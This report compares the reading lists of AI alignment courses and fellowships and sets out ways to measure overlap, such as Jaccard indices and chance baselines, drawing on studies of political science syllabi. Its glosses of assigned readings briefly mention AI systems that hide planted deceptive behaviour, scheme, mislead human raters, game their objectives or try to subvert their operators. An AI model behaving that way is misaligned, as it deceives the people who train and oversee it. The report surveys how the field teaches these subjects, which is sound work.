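# Measuring agreement across AI alignment reading lists and syllabi

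## The curricula and what agreement between them means

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. People enter the field through short online courses, training programmes, student reading groups and university classes, each with its own curriculum of planned topics, readings and exercises. Comparing these curricula is one way to find out whether newcomers learn a common body of knowledge wherever they start.

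### Why common teaching counts as a sign of a settled field

In many sciences, students at different universities learn much the same material. The best-known account of why this matters is *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean a past achievement that a scientific community accepts as the foundation for its further work. Students prepare to join the community by studying its paradigms, and because they all learn from "the same concrete models", they seldom disagree openly about fundamentals later. Kuhn contrasted this with optics before Newton, when several schools competed and each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

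Kuhn also observed that a group usually founded its own journals and societies and claimed a special place in the curriculum around the time it first accepted a single paradigm. He limited that observation to the period before specialization became prestigious in itself, so on his account a young field today can have courses without a consensus.

Sociologists later tried to measure the connection. Pfeffer (1993), in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, reviewed a survey in which Lodahl and Gordon asked faculty and chairs in 20 departments of physics, chemistry, sociology and political science to rank seven fields by how much consensus each had. The rankings largely matched. The social scientists also reported less agreement than the physical scientists over course content, graduate degree requirements and the content of survey courses. Pfeffer noted that such a survey may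 capture perceived rather than actual consensus. Other researchers therefore used indirect measures, such as the length of dissertations and the longest chain of courses in which each is a prerequisite for the next. A scale built from such measures correlated above 0.8 with the survey results for the same seven fields. The encyclopedia article *Academic Disciplines* also lists similar education and absorption of the same technical literature among the indicators of consensus.

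Evans, Gomez and McFarland (2016), in *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text*, recount that in 1983 Cole found consensus in the knowledge that undergraduate textbooks codify. At the research frontier, he found few differences between the "hardest" and "softest" disciplines. Common teaching is therefore reasonable evidence about a field's codified core but weak evidence about what its active researchers agree on, and this limitation matters a good deal for a field as young as alignment.

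Alignment courses teach material close to that frontier. In a passage quoted on the website Clerestory, Kuhn wrote that natural science students rely mainly on textbooks until they begin their own research, in the third or fourth year of graduate work. The alignment courses described below rely heavily on research papers and essays, some published in the same year as the course. When several courses assign the same paper, this may show that their designers find it important, even if its central question is still open.

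### The programmes and courses

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is a free online course of 30 hours in six units. Participants take it in six days at five hours a day, or in six weeks at five hours a week. For each unit they spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join around eight others for a two-hour video discussion with an AI safety expert. The course is for researchers, engineers and people early in their careers who already know roughly how developers train large language models. It descends from AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a reading course that Richard Ngo compiled. BlueDot, a nonprofit that began in 2022, now says it has trained more than 10,000 people; in an older description, it said over 5,000. Both totals include people who took its courses on AI governance and biosecurity, so probably fewer have studied alignment in any depth.

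ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is an in-person bootcamp in London that lasts four to five weeks. Its ninth run began on October 5, 2026 and ends on November 6, with around 30 places. On most days participants do a short set of required readings, then work through coding exercises in pairs. The first week, on the basics of neural networks, is optional, and participants spend the last week on a research project. Applicants need good Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth run, which 26 people finished. Twelve of them held doctorates or were working towards them. The organisers do not consider the programme a true entry point to the field.

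The ARENA exercises are also public, so people can study them alone. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) counts five chapters, the largest of which covers the inner workings of transformer models and contains 12 exercise sets. In a recent ARENA set, participants replicate two papers on linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. A paper can therefore be central to this curriculum because participants replicate it in code, and a comparison of assigned readings alone may miss it.

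MATS is harder to compare with a course, because it is a research fellowship and most of what a fellow learns depends on the project. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the name stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, and the Winter 2027 programme will take 40 hours a week for 12 weeks. The current programme, described in MATS's *Autumn 2026*, lasts 10 weeks, from September 28 to December 4, in Berkeley and London. Applicants choose among seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, and policy and governance, and then among streams in which one or more mentors pursue a research agenda. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and can attend seminars and workshops. Some stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Adults with any background may apply and do not need earlier experience in AI safety.

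MATS's closest equivalent to a course curriculum is a series of weekly discussion groups. MATS published the readings and questions for the groups it ran in Summer 2024, which lasted five weeks and covered one overarching question a week. Any comparison that uses this list compares a two-year-old side activity with the main content of other programmes.

Student reading groups require less time. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), from a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is an eight-week introduction that ran in summer 2026. Participants meet weekly in small sections with experienced teaching assistants and have no assigned work outside the meetings. Those who need it can take a self-paced introduction to machine learning. MAIA also keeps its spring 2026 curriculum online, so readers can see what the organisers changed between terms.

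University courses add prerequisites, assignments and grades. Harvard's *CS 2881R*, which Boaz Barak taught in autumn 2025, is a graduate course of 13 lectures for students comfortable with proofs, probability and basic machine learning. A group of students was due to present an experiment at each lecture. Many guest lecturers came from AI companies, and Barak, who also works at OpenAI, disclosed that position as a potential conflict of interest.

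CS120, as offered in autumn 2024 (Stanford, 2024), requires less preparation. It includes an optional recap of machine learning and advice for students who have never read a research paper. Attendance is mandatory, students take a quiz each week, and a final project makes up a third of the grade.

Princeton's *COS 598A* (spring 2025) is an advanced seminar in which a short lecture is usually followed by debates about papers. One student presents each paper, two defend it and two criticise it, much as conference reviewers would. The debates count for 35% of the grade and a team project for 50%. Later runs of all three university courses may differ from these schedules.

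### Core and optional readings

A core reading is a text that a course requires or expects participants to read. Everything else on the list is optional. The courses differ in where they draw this line and how strictly they enforce it.

Stanford separates required from optional readings most firmly. It lists them separately for each lecture, and its quizzes exclude optional readings unless a lecture covered them. Harvard labels some items "pre reading" and leaves the rest as resources. In its session on how developers train modern language models, five items carry the label and ten do not (own count, from the autumn 2025 schedule). MAIA uses three tiers, core, recommended and further. Its *Week 6*, on interpretability and evaluations, has eight recommended and fifteen further readings in addition to the core ones (own count, from the summer 2026 list). Because MAIA has no work outside the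 meetings, the two lower tiers are best treated as optional.

The MATS organisers chose core readings in 2024 because many fellows could not find time for the whole list and the organisers thought some texts were more valuable than others. "Core" therefore reflects both a judgement of importance and a limit on reading time, and the two are hard to separate. Organisers can leave a text off a core list because it is long, even when they rate it highly.

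The Princeton seminar has no core readings in this sense. Students pick papers for debate from a list of suggestions or propose their own, and they write at least four responses to papers of their choice. Two students could therefore finish the seminar having read quite different papers.

Whether two curricula agree on a text can depend on these labels. One example is Joe Carlsmith's long 2023 report on scheming, the possibility that an AI system behaves well during training in order to gain power later. MATS made only the abstract and introduction core reading. Harvard lists the report among the resources for its session on scheming, without the "pre reading" label. The two curricula therefore match if one counts all listed texts, but not if one counts only core readings. The report might still count as core reading at Harvard, though, because no text in that session carries the label and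 the course expects students to do the reading in advance.

### Three levels of agreement

Two curricula can agree on texts, concepts or conclusions. Agreement on one does not guarantee agreement on the others, so each needs its own evidence.

Two curricula agree on texts when they assign the same works. This is the easiest level of agreement to check, because many courses publish their reading lists and databases of university syllabi record which works instructors assign together. A match is stronger evidence when two designers chose the same paper independently than when one course copied its readings from the other, because copied readings reflect only one set of choices.

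Two curricula agree on concepts when they teach the same ideas, even if they use different works. For instance, BlueDot, ARENA and MAIA all cover AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to subvert its operators. ARENA teaches largely through code, and the other two through reading and discussion. A researcher can measure this kind of agreement by checking each curriculum's weekly topics, learning objectives and exercises against a fixed list of concepts. This takes some judgement, because one word can cover several ideas. Princeton's course description refers to systems "aligned with the intention of their builder", while its schedule includes the question of how to align models to human values. These are different targets, because a builder may intend something that conflicts with other people's values.

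Agreement on conclusions means the people who design the curricula, or those who complete them, hold the same views on the questions the courses raise. Two courses can teach the same concept and still disagree on conclusions, as MIT and Princeton do on outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns whether developers specify the goal they actually want, and inner alignment concerns whether the trained model adopts that goal. MIT's MAIA gives each its own week, covering badly specified rewards under outer alignment, and deception and goal misgeneralization (a model competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations) under inner alignment.

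Princeton covers much of the same ground in one session, so a concept checklist would show the distinction between "outer" and "inner" failures in both curricula. But the courses differ in whether they treat it as settled. MAIA builds two weeks on the distinction, while Princeton invites students to dispute it by suggesting a 2023 text by Shah whose title describes sorting failures this way as often confused. It would be a stretch to infer that the Princeton instructors reject the distinction, since Shah's text is one of 18 suggestions for that session (own count) and students may never have chosen it.

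Reading lists are poor evidence for conclusions because course designers often assign texts that contradict each other. MATS made three texts core in its week on governance. The first is a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI for an international agency whose approval would be required to train large models. The second is an explanation by the research organisation METR of policies under which companies commit to stop scaling if specified danger signs appear. The third is an essay on how regulation could increase the risk of extinction. A reader would struggle to accept all three in full. MAIA similarly asks participants for the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to detect deceptive AI.

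Finding out what people conclude requires asking them. Surveys of experts and statements by course designers provide direct evidence, though experts who never took or taught a course can only speak for the field at large. Princeton collects a small amount of such evidence from its own students. The audience scores each debated paper on a conference reviewer's scale before the debate and again after the discussion. Unlike a reading list, these scores record students' opinions, though only for or against a single paper rather than on alignment as a whole.

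## How overlap between reading lists is measured

Counting the works that two reading lists share is simple, but the result depends heavily on what the researcher decides beforehand: which lists to compare, from which year, whether to count optional readings, and when to treat two entries as the same work. Political scientists have made these decisions for many graduate courses, and their studies provide a procedure to follow and some figures to compare against.

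### Choosing the lists

The lists being compared should serve the same purpose. A list that covers a whole field will share few titles with a list for a course on one topic within it, even if the two designers agree about what matters. McMahon, Alcantara and Stephenson (2020), in *The Qualifying Field Exam*, mostly avoided this problem by collecting only lists for the exam that PhD students in political science must pass before they start serious work on a dissertation. Of the 18 Canadian universities that offer Canadian politics as an exam field, 16 sent their lists and two had no set list, so the sample is close to complete.

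Four of the 16 lists were course syllabi rather than official exam lists. To see whether this mattered, the researchers compared the works that appeared on more than half of the lists of each type, which came to 19 works for the exam lists and 16 for the syllabi. They concluded that there was no real difference, partly because the works had similar publication dates. That seems a little generous, since the two sets share only nine of 26 different works. The syllabus set is also based on very few lists, so a work needed to appear on only three syllabi to be included.

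Taccone, Fynn and Borba had to mix types of list more heavily in *A Unified Canon?*. They examined how 21 universities in nine Latin American countries teach comparative politics, the study of political systems across countries. They asked each university for its exam list. If it had none, they asked for the syllabus of its core seminar, and failing that, for syllabi from two or three other seminars.

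On average, 53% of the readings on the exam lists from four universities also appeared at another university in the sample, compared with 36% at the 17 universities that supplied syllabi (own calculation from the study's figures). There are only four exam lists, and they range from 21% to 67%, so the gap may be due to chance. But the type of document could explain some of it, because one of the syllabi was for a course on relations between levels of government.

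Availability also limits which reading lists can be compared. Andrews, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) found only 24 usable syllabi for *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education*, and attributed the small number to paywalls and restricted access. Alignment lists are easier to collect, but courses that publish theirs may differ from those that do not.

### Fixing the year

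A list cannot include texts that appeared after it was compiled, so lists from different years differ partly because of their dates. This may matter little in an established field. McMahon and her co-authors gathered their lists in autumn 2016 and summer 2018, and the most common reading on them dates from 1968. Taccone and colleagues compared the current lists of two universities with versions from 2008 and 2012 and found few changes, mostly additions of newer work.

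Alignment courses often assign papers published the same year, so a two-year gap between lists matters much more than it would in a field that assigns older work. It is best to compare lists from the same term. If that is impossible, the researcher can limit the newer list to works that came out before the older one was final. For instance, the MATS discussion readings from Summer 2024 would be compared only with the older readings in a 2026 course. This tests whether the two designers agree on the earlier literature, but it cannot show which newer works MATS would choose today.

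### Deciding whether optional readings count

Required readings are better evidence than optional ones of what an instructor wants every student to learn. Jeff Colgan, a political scientist who described his research in The Conversation, used only required readings. His 73 syllabi from 42 US universities contained 4,148 of them, or about 57 each (own calculation). Including optional readings makes a comparison less sensitive to limits on reading time, such as those that shaped the MATS core list.

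Both comparisons are therefore worth running. The core-only version counts a text as shared only if both courses require it, and it has to leave out courses without core readings, such as the Princeton seminar.

### Matching versions of one work

Two entries can look different and still refer to the same work. Hardt and Smith (2018), in *What's in a Syllabus?*, counted Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* as one title across its 1979 and 2010 editions. The Latin American study treated translations as the same text, so it counted Juan Linz's book on the breakdown of democracies eight times, six in Spanish and two in English.

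Alignment lists need more rules, because the same research often circulates as a paper, a blog post and a recorded talk. One workable approach is to match the lists twice, strictly and loosely:

| The two entries | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint and published version, two editions, or a translation | Same work | Same work |
| A paper and its authors' own blog summary or talk | Different | Same work |
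| A paper and a summary by someone else | Different | Different |
| A whole book and one of its chapters | Different | Same work |
| Two different chapters of one book | Different | Different |

The strict rule measures whether students read the same text, and the loose rule measures whether they read about the same research in its authors' words. Both rules are defensible, because a blog summary may omit the methods and limitations that a paper describes, but two designers who choose different versions have both judged the research worth teaching.

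A work that appears twice on one list should count once. Spelling errors and shortened titles also need checking, because every missed match lowers the measured overlap. The Canadian team checked a random 10% of the entries from each list. If a language model does the matching, someone should check the matches by hand, as Andrews and colleagues did with their model's counts.

### Computing the overlap

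Suppose one list has m works, another has n works, and s works appear on both. The two most useful measures are:

Jaccard index = s / (m + n − s)

Overlap coefficient = s / (the smaller of m and n)

The Jaccard index divides the number of works that two lists share by the total number of works on the two lists, counting each shared work once. The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared works by the length of the shorter list. Both measures range from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1.

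Two lists of 30 and 20 works that share 5 contain 45 different works, so their Jaccard index is 5/45, or 0.11. Their overlap coefficient is 5/20, or 0.25. Even if all 20 works on the shorter list were also on the longer one, the Jaccard index would be only 20/30, or 0.67. The Jaccard index cannot exceed the length of the shorter list divided by the length of the longer one.

This limit can be severe. The Canadian exam lists range from 44 to 525 works, and the highest possible Jaccard index between the shortest and the longest is 0.08 (own calculation). The overlap coefficient could still reach 1, but it can overstate agreement, because a list of 525 works may contain most of a short list simply by being long. Reporting both measures along with the list lengths shows readers which problem applies.

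Some studies instead divide the number of shared works by the length of one of the two lists. This gives two possible values for each pair, here 5/30 and 5/20, so a study has to state which list it used. The Latin American study gives 0.84 as the share of mainstream readings at the Pontifical Catholic University of Peru that also appear at the University of the Andes in Colombia. That is hard to reconcile with its report that the Peruvian university has 200 readings and shares only 42 of them with any other university. The denominator was probably smaller than the full mainstream list.

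For a group of k lists, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The average is:

Average Jaccard index = (sum of the index over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

The average index can misrepresent a group of lists. Suppose a third list, of 25 works, shares 11 with the list of 30 and none with the list of 20. The indices for the three pairs are 0.11, 0.25 and 0. Their average, 0.12, does not show that one pair has nothing in common, so the highest and lowest values should be reported with it.

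The remaining measure describes a single work:

Share of lists = (number of lists that include the work) / k

The share of lists that include a work is the measure to use when looking for a shared core, though the size of that core depends on the threshold. Of the works on the 16 Canadian lists, none appears on every list, five appear on at least 75% of the lists, and 27 appear on at least 50% (own count from the published table). Syllabus databases can also be used to count how often two works appear together, but these counts compare works rather than lists.

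The earlier decisions can change all of these figures. In the example of 30 and 20 works, if a loose matching rule finds two more shared works, the Jaccard index rises from 0.11 to 7/43, or 0.16. If the strict rule applies and only core works count, 12 on the first list and 10 on the second, the index is 3/19 (0.16) with three matches and 1/21 (0.05) with one. The same two courses can therefore look three times as similar under one set of reasonable choices as under another.

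### How much overlap chance would produce

Two lists will usually share a few works even if their designers choose at random from the same literature. If the pool contains N works, each work on the second list has a chance of m/N of also being on the first. With n works on the second list, the expected number of shared works is:

Expected shared works = mn / N

For lists of 30 and 20 works, this gives 3 shared works from a pool of 200 and 0.6 from a pool of 1,000. Whether five shared works are impressive depends on the size of the pool, as the following figures show (own calculation, for random draws without replacement):

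| Works in the pool | Expected number shared | Chance of sharing 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 13.3 | 100% |
| 200 | 3 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.02% |

The pool of 45 contains only the works on the two lists. This is a bad choice, because two lists of these lengths drawn from 45 works must share at least five. A better pool would combine the works on many lists about the same subject. Even that pool would omit suitable texts that no designer chose, so the true pool is probably larger and the true baseline lower.

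The overlap expected by chance depends on how many texts an alignment course might reasonably assign, which can't be known exactly. Almost any overlap would look remarkable if the pool included every paper and blog post on the subject, while even substantial agreement could look like luck if the pool included only texts already popular with course designers. The sensible response is to report the chance baseline for two or three pools and check whether the conclusion holds for each.

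The formula also assumes that every work in the pool is equally likely to be chosen. In practice, designers favour well-known works, which raises the overlap above mn/N. Researchers testing whether a field has a shared core should not remove this extra overlap, because it is what they want to measure. But it can mislead researchers testing whether one course copied another, since two designers may independently choose the same famous paper.

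### What political scientists found when they counted titles

No work appeared on all 16 of the Canadian politics reading lists that McMahon and her co-authors studied, which had 2,953 entries in total. The most common work, a 1968 article by Alan Cairns on Canada's electoral and party systems, appeared on 14 lists. Another 1,747 works appeared on only one list each, making up 59% of all entries (own calculation). The researchers had expected Canadian politics to be an easy case because it concerns one country and has a fairly small research community, but they concluded that the subfield has no substantial canon.

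That conclusion is fair if a canon means works that everyone has read. A department that hires a graduate from elsewhere cannot assume that the person knows any particular text. But the departments do seem to agree on a small set of texts, to which they add many of their own. Twenty-seven works appear on at least half of the lists, and an average department assigns about 17 of them. If the departments had drawn lists of average length at random from a pool of 2,000 works, roughly the number of different works in the data, fewer than one work would be expected to appear on eight or more lists (own calculations).

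The Latin American study's conclusion was more positive. Its 21 universities assigned 1,886 readings, and on average 39% of a university's readings (range 12.5% to 68%) were also assigned by at least one of the others. This measure is lenient because a match at any of the 20 other universities counts. If each shared reading appeared at only one other university, a university would share an average of about 2% of its readings with each of the others (own calculation).

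Still, some titles recur. José Antonio Cheibub's *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* has a count of 16, Gary Cox's *Making Votes Count* has 14, and the tenth-ranked title has seven.

The researchers also found that most of the overlap was among readings from publishers and journals in Scopus, a large index of academic publications. These made up about 80% of all readings. Another 15% compared countries but came from outlets outside the index, often Latin American ones, and universities seldom chose the same readings from this group. There was therefore a unified canon in the first group but not in the second, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

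Larger samples of individual courses show less repetition. Hardt and Smith's dataset contains 840 syllabi from US doctoral courses in political science, including 162 in international relations. James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" appeared 63 times in those 162. Waltz's book appeared 45 times, and another article by Fearon 41 times. If no syllabus lists the same work twice, the three works appeared in 39%, 28% and 25% of the syllabi (own calculation).

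| Study | Lists compared | Count for the most common work | Highest possible share of lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahon and colleagues | 16 Canadian politics exam lists and syllabi | 14 | 88% |
| Taccone and colleagues | Comparative politics lists from 21 universities | 16 | 76% |
| Hardt and Smith | 162 international relations syllabi | 63 | 39% |

An exam list tries to cover a whole field, while many of the 162 syllabi probably belong to specialised courses, so the drop from 88% to 39% does not mean that scholars of international relations agree less than scholars of Canadian politics. List length also matters, because a short alignment course with 20 or 30 core readings has much less room for any given text than the Canadian lists, which average 185 works.

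These studies still help to interpret a low figure. None of them found a work on every list, so it would not be surprising if alignment courses had no universal text. If the leading work appeared in 40% of alignment courses, it would be about as common as the leading work in international relations courses. That is a fairly low standard, though, because social scientists reported weaker agreement over course content in the survey Pfeffer reviewed.

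### What shared titles cannot show

Title overlap misses agreement when two courses teach the same topic with different readings. For example, one course may introduce badly specified rewards with a research paper and another with a blog post by someone else. Emmons and Moravcsik examined the content of syllabi on qualitative research methods and found "substantial convergence" on a core of training, which a count of titles alone could have missed.

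The Canadian lists have a milder version of the same problem. Donald Savoie is the only author on all 16 lists, but his most commonly assigned book is on 11. Cairns is on 15 lists, which together assign 24 different works by Cairns. Departments agree more on assigning these two authors than on which of their works to assign. They also agree more on topics than on titles. Of the 14 lists with subject headings, 13 have one for federalism.

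Title counts also ignore emphasis, so a paper that occupies a whole week has the same weight as one in a long list of suggestions. A researcher could weight each work by class time, but many reading lists do not record this.

The opposite error occurs when two courses assign the same text for contrary purposes. One might base its later sessions on an essay about why advanced AI would seek power, while the other asks students to find the flaws in it. McMahon and her co-authors made a similar point about exam questions. When asked what explains institutional change, students in one department might draw on a wide range of theories, while students in another might use only rational choice and formal models. Princeton's debates produce this kind of disagreement among students in one classroom who were assigned the same text.

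## Which readings current alignment courses share

A search in October 2026 found no published count of the readings that alignment curricula share. The closest work was an analysis on the forum LessWrong of 200 papers treated as the field's canon. In a comment on it, josh l objected that the papers were whatever LessWrong users, the research centre CHAI and the researchers Dan Hendrycks and Boaz Barak regard as canonical, and that this choice shapes the conclusions. Because the papers were selected this way, the collection cannot test whether a canon exists. josh l also mentioned that one of the 200, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, has about 5,000 citing papers on Google Scholar. It is not among the readings counted below, which come from seven lists.

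All the counts and calculations that follow are own counts.

### The lists and the matching rules

Three of the lists have core readings that can be counted for all or nearly all of the programme. *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), from a student group, separates core from further readings in most weeks. *AI Futurism Reading List* comes from a discussion group that Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, ran for fellows in 2026. Its "recommended" readings count as core here. The third list, which MATS used in winter 2023–24, is about two years older than the newest lists. Every reading on it that is not marked optional counts as core.

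The count covers only part of three other lists. For MIT's student group, MAIA, it includes the core readings from *Week 2* through *Week 5*. For BlueDot Impact's Technical AI Safety course, it includes core readings from *Unit 1* through *Unit 4*, but doesn't cover any of those units completely. For Harvard, it includes the nine texts marked as pre-reading for the sessions on model training and on recursive self-improvement. Princeton's list is included only when optional readings are counted.

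| List | Year | Core readings counted | All readings counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spring 2025* | 2025 | 35 | 68 |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | 50 | about 150 |
| MATS | 2023–24 (older) | 30 | 49 |
| MAIA | 2026 | 17 (partial) | 116 (partial) |
| BlueDot Impact | 2026 | 24 (partial) | 37 (partial) |
| Harvard | 2025 | 9 (partial) | 35 (partial) |
| Princeton | 2025 | none | at least 123 |

The count excludes three candidates. Stanford's schedule dates from autumn 2024 and lists the required readings for several lectures as to be decided. The Toronto fellowship TAISI describes its curriculum as almost a copy of BlueDot's separate AI Alignment course, so it would add little independent evidence. MATS based its summer 2024 discussion list largely on the winter list, which is already in the count.

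The main count uses the strict matching rule, which treats a paper and its authors' blog post as different works. An entry counts as a blog post only if its title or the note beside it shows that it is one. A list that assigns a few sections of a paper counts as assigning the paper. Alternatives to a recommended reading count as optional.

This comparison excludes introductory machine learning, company safety policies, and pages on which organisations describe their own work. It leaves out week 5 of the MATS list, which consists mostly of such pages, and week 7, because attendance was highly optional. If company policies counted, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would be on three lists. MATS and Redwood both include it, and BlueDot offers it to participants who choose Anthropic from four companies to study.

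### Core readings rarely match

The closest pair is *Spring 2025*, with 35 core readings, and MAIA, with 17. They share five:

- *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post about AI systems that satisfied the letter of their objective and missed its point
- *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2024 paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training
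- *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which deliberately planted deceptive behaviour survived safety training
- *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a 2024 essay
- *AI Control*, the paper that tests safeguards of the kind the essay calls for

Jaccard index = 5 / (35 + 17 − 5) = 5/47 = 0.11

Overlap coefficient = 5/17 = 0.29

The other pairs share less. Each cell gives the number of shared core readings, with the Jaccard index in brackets.

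| | Redwood Research | MATS | MAIA | BlueDot Impact | Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spring 2025* | 3 (0.04) | 2 (0.03) | 5 (0.11) | 1 (0.02) | 0 |
| Redwood Research | | 2 (0.03) | 2 (0.03) | 0 | 1 (0.02) |
| MATS | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MAIA | | | | 2 (0.05) | 0 |
| BlueDot Impact | | | | | 0 |

The average index is 0.02, and seven of the 15 pairs share no works. The three fuller lists average only 0.03 among themselves, so the partial lists are not the main reason for the low overlap. Of the 149 different works on the six lists, 135 appear on only one list. These make up 82% of all entries, compared with 59% on the Canadian politics lists. The Canadian study had more and much longer lists, which gave each work more chances to recur, so the gap exaggerates the difference between the fields.

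*The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* and *AI Control* are the only works that are core reading on three lists, and both are about AI control. Redwood Research produced both, and its own reading list is one of the three. Without that list, no core reading would appear more than twice. Redwood also tells readers they can treat the part of its control week containing *AI Control* as optional. But two student groups chose both works, so their count does not depend entirely on Redwood promoting its own work.

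Twelve more works are core on two lists. Besides the three that the student lists share, they are:

| Core reading | Lists |
|---|---|
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | *Spring 2025*, Redwood Research |
| *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | *Spring 2025*, BlueDot Impact |
| Epoch AI's page of trends in AI | *Spring 2025*, MATS |
| *Primer on Safety Standards and Regulations* | *Spring 2025*, MATS |
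| Carlsmith's report on scheming (summary) | Redwood Research, MATS |
| *What failure looks like* | Redwood Research, MATS |
| *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* | Redwood Research, Harvard |
| *Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?* | MAIA, BlueDot Impact |
| *Chain of Thought Monitorability* | MAIA, BlueDot Impact |

Of these 14 shared works, five are conceptual arguments or stories about how AI could go wrong, three demonstrate misbehaviour, three concern oversight or control, two are about trends or forecasts, and one is about regulation. None introduces a method for training models. Training methods are a standard topic in these courses, so the designers evidently teach them from different texts.

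If Harvard's unlabelled session on scheming counted as core, Carlsmith's report would be core on a third list, and the number of works on three lists would rise from two to three.

Some of the zeros are intentional. MATS wrote its list for fellows who "should have completed the AISF Alignment Course", an earlier BlueDot course, so repeating introductory texts would have wasted their time.

### How the core overlap compares with chance

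The overlap between *Spring 2025* and MAIA would be hard to explain by luck unless the literature were very small:

| Works in the pool | Expected number shared | Chance of sharing 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | 4.0 | 37% |
| 500 | 1.2 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.02% |

The pool of 149 contains only the core readings on the six lists, so it is too small. Adding optional readings and Princeton brings it to about 490 different works, so 500 is a more reasonable minimum. These probabilities are for a single pair, and this pair was the highest of the 15, but the result would still be unusual with a pool of 500 works.

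Summed over every pair of lists, the number of shared works is 18. Random choices from a pool of 500 works would produce about 22, and from a pool of 1,000 about 11. Two works appear on three or more lists, compared with about 1.4 expected by chance from the smaller pool and 0.4 from the larger. The true pool probably exceeds 500, so there may be some agreement beyond chance, but it is weak.

Courses share fewer readings partly because they cover different topics. Redwood assigns 20 core readings on control and seven on how soon and how fast powerful AI might arrive. Harvard assigns papers on how developers train reasoning models. Two course designers could agree about every text on control and still share few readings if only one of them spent a week on control.

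### What changes when optional readings count

Including optional readings makes the courses look more alike. The six lists compared so far now share 84 works when added up over the 15 pairs, up from 18. Only one of those pairs still has nothing in common. The average Jaccard index rises less, from 0.02 to between 0.03 and 0.04, because the lists also become much longer. Princeton can now be included:

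| | Redwood Research | MATS | MAIA | BlueDot Impact | Harvard | Princeton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spring 2025* | 5 (0.02) | 4 (0.04) | 27 (0.17) | 4 (0.04) | 2 (0.02) | 16 (0.09) |
| Redwood Research | | 4 (0.02) | 17 (0.07) | 1 (0.01) | 5 (0.03) | 1 (under 0.01) |
| MATS | | | 4 (0.02) | 0 | 1 (0.01) | 0 |
| MAIA | | | | 7 (0.05) | 2 (0.01) | 12 (0.05) |
| BlueDot Impact | | | | | 1 (0.01) | 2 (0.01) |
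| Harvard | | | | | | 4 (0.03) |

Seventeen works now appear on three or more lists. The last column gives the number of lists on which each work is core. Princeton's list can never be included in that number.

| Work | Kind | Lists, out of 7 | Core on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI* (Bai, 2022) | Training method | 6 | 1 |
| *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (Greenblatt, 2024) | Argument | 4 | 3 |
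| *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, 2022) | Demonstration | 4 | 0 |
| *AI Control* (Greenblatt, 2024) | Control method | 3 | 3 |
| *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, 2020) | Demonstration | 3 | 2 |
| *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, 2024) | Demonstration | 3 | 2 |
| *Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) | Demonstration | 3 | 2 |
| Report on scheming (Carlsmith, 2023) | Argument | 3 | 2 |
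| *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) | Argument | 3 | 2 |
| *Goal misgeneralization: why correct specifications aren't enough for correct goals* (Shah, 2022) | Demonstration | 3 | 1 |
| *Weak-to-strong generalization* (Burns, 2023) | Oversight method | 3 | 1 |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, 2024) | Oversight method | 3 | 1 |
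| *Toy models of superposition* (Elhage, 2022) | Interpretability | 3 | 1 |
| *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, 2023) | Interpretability | 3 | 1 |
| *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022) | Forecast | 3 | 1 |
| *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* (Casper, 2023) | Training method | 3 | 0 |
| *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (Bowman, 2022) | Oversight method | 3 | 0 |

*Constitutional AI*, the most widely listed work, describes how Anthropic trained a model with feedback from another AI that followed written principles. It is core only at Harvard. Two works, the essay on control and the Langosco paper, are on four lists each. The essay is core on three of its lists, while the Langosco paper is core on none unless Harvard's unlabelled session counts. Apart from the two control texts, no work is core on more than two lists, so the courses agree more about which works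 to list than about which ones every student should read.

For oversight of advanced models, the course designers drew on many of the same works but ranked them differently. *Spring 2025* lists the weak-to-strong paper and the debate paper by Khan and colleagues as core readings. BlueDot lists both as optional and makes its own introductory article core, and MAIA chose the same article. Princeton suggests the weak-to-strong paper for debate, while MAIA recommends the paper by Khan and colleagues.

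Reading time explains part of the difference. *Unit 3* of BlueDot Impact's AI Alignment course allows 2 hours 20 minutes for RLHF and related methods, and makes *Constitutional AI* core. The equivalent part of its Technical AI Safety course allows 35 minutes and makes the paper optional. The change from core to optional may therefore reflect the time available more than the paper's importance.

The longer table contains six works on methods for training, overseeing or controlling models, five demonstrations of misbehaviour, three arguments, two works on interpretability and one forecast. In the core readings, by contrast, arguments and stories were the most common. This may be because course designers prefer accessible essays for required reading and put technical papers on the optional list, but the counts are too small to establish that.

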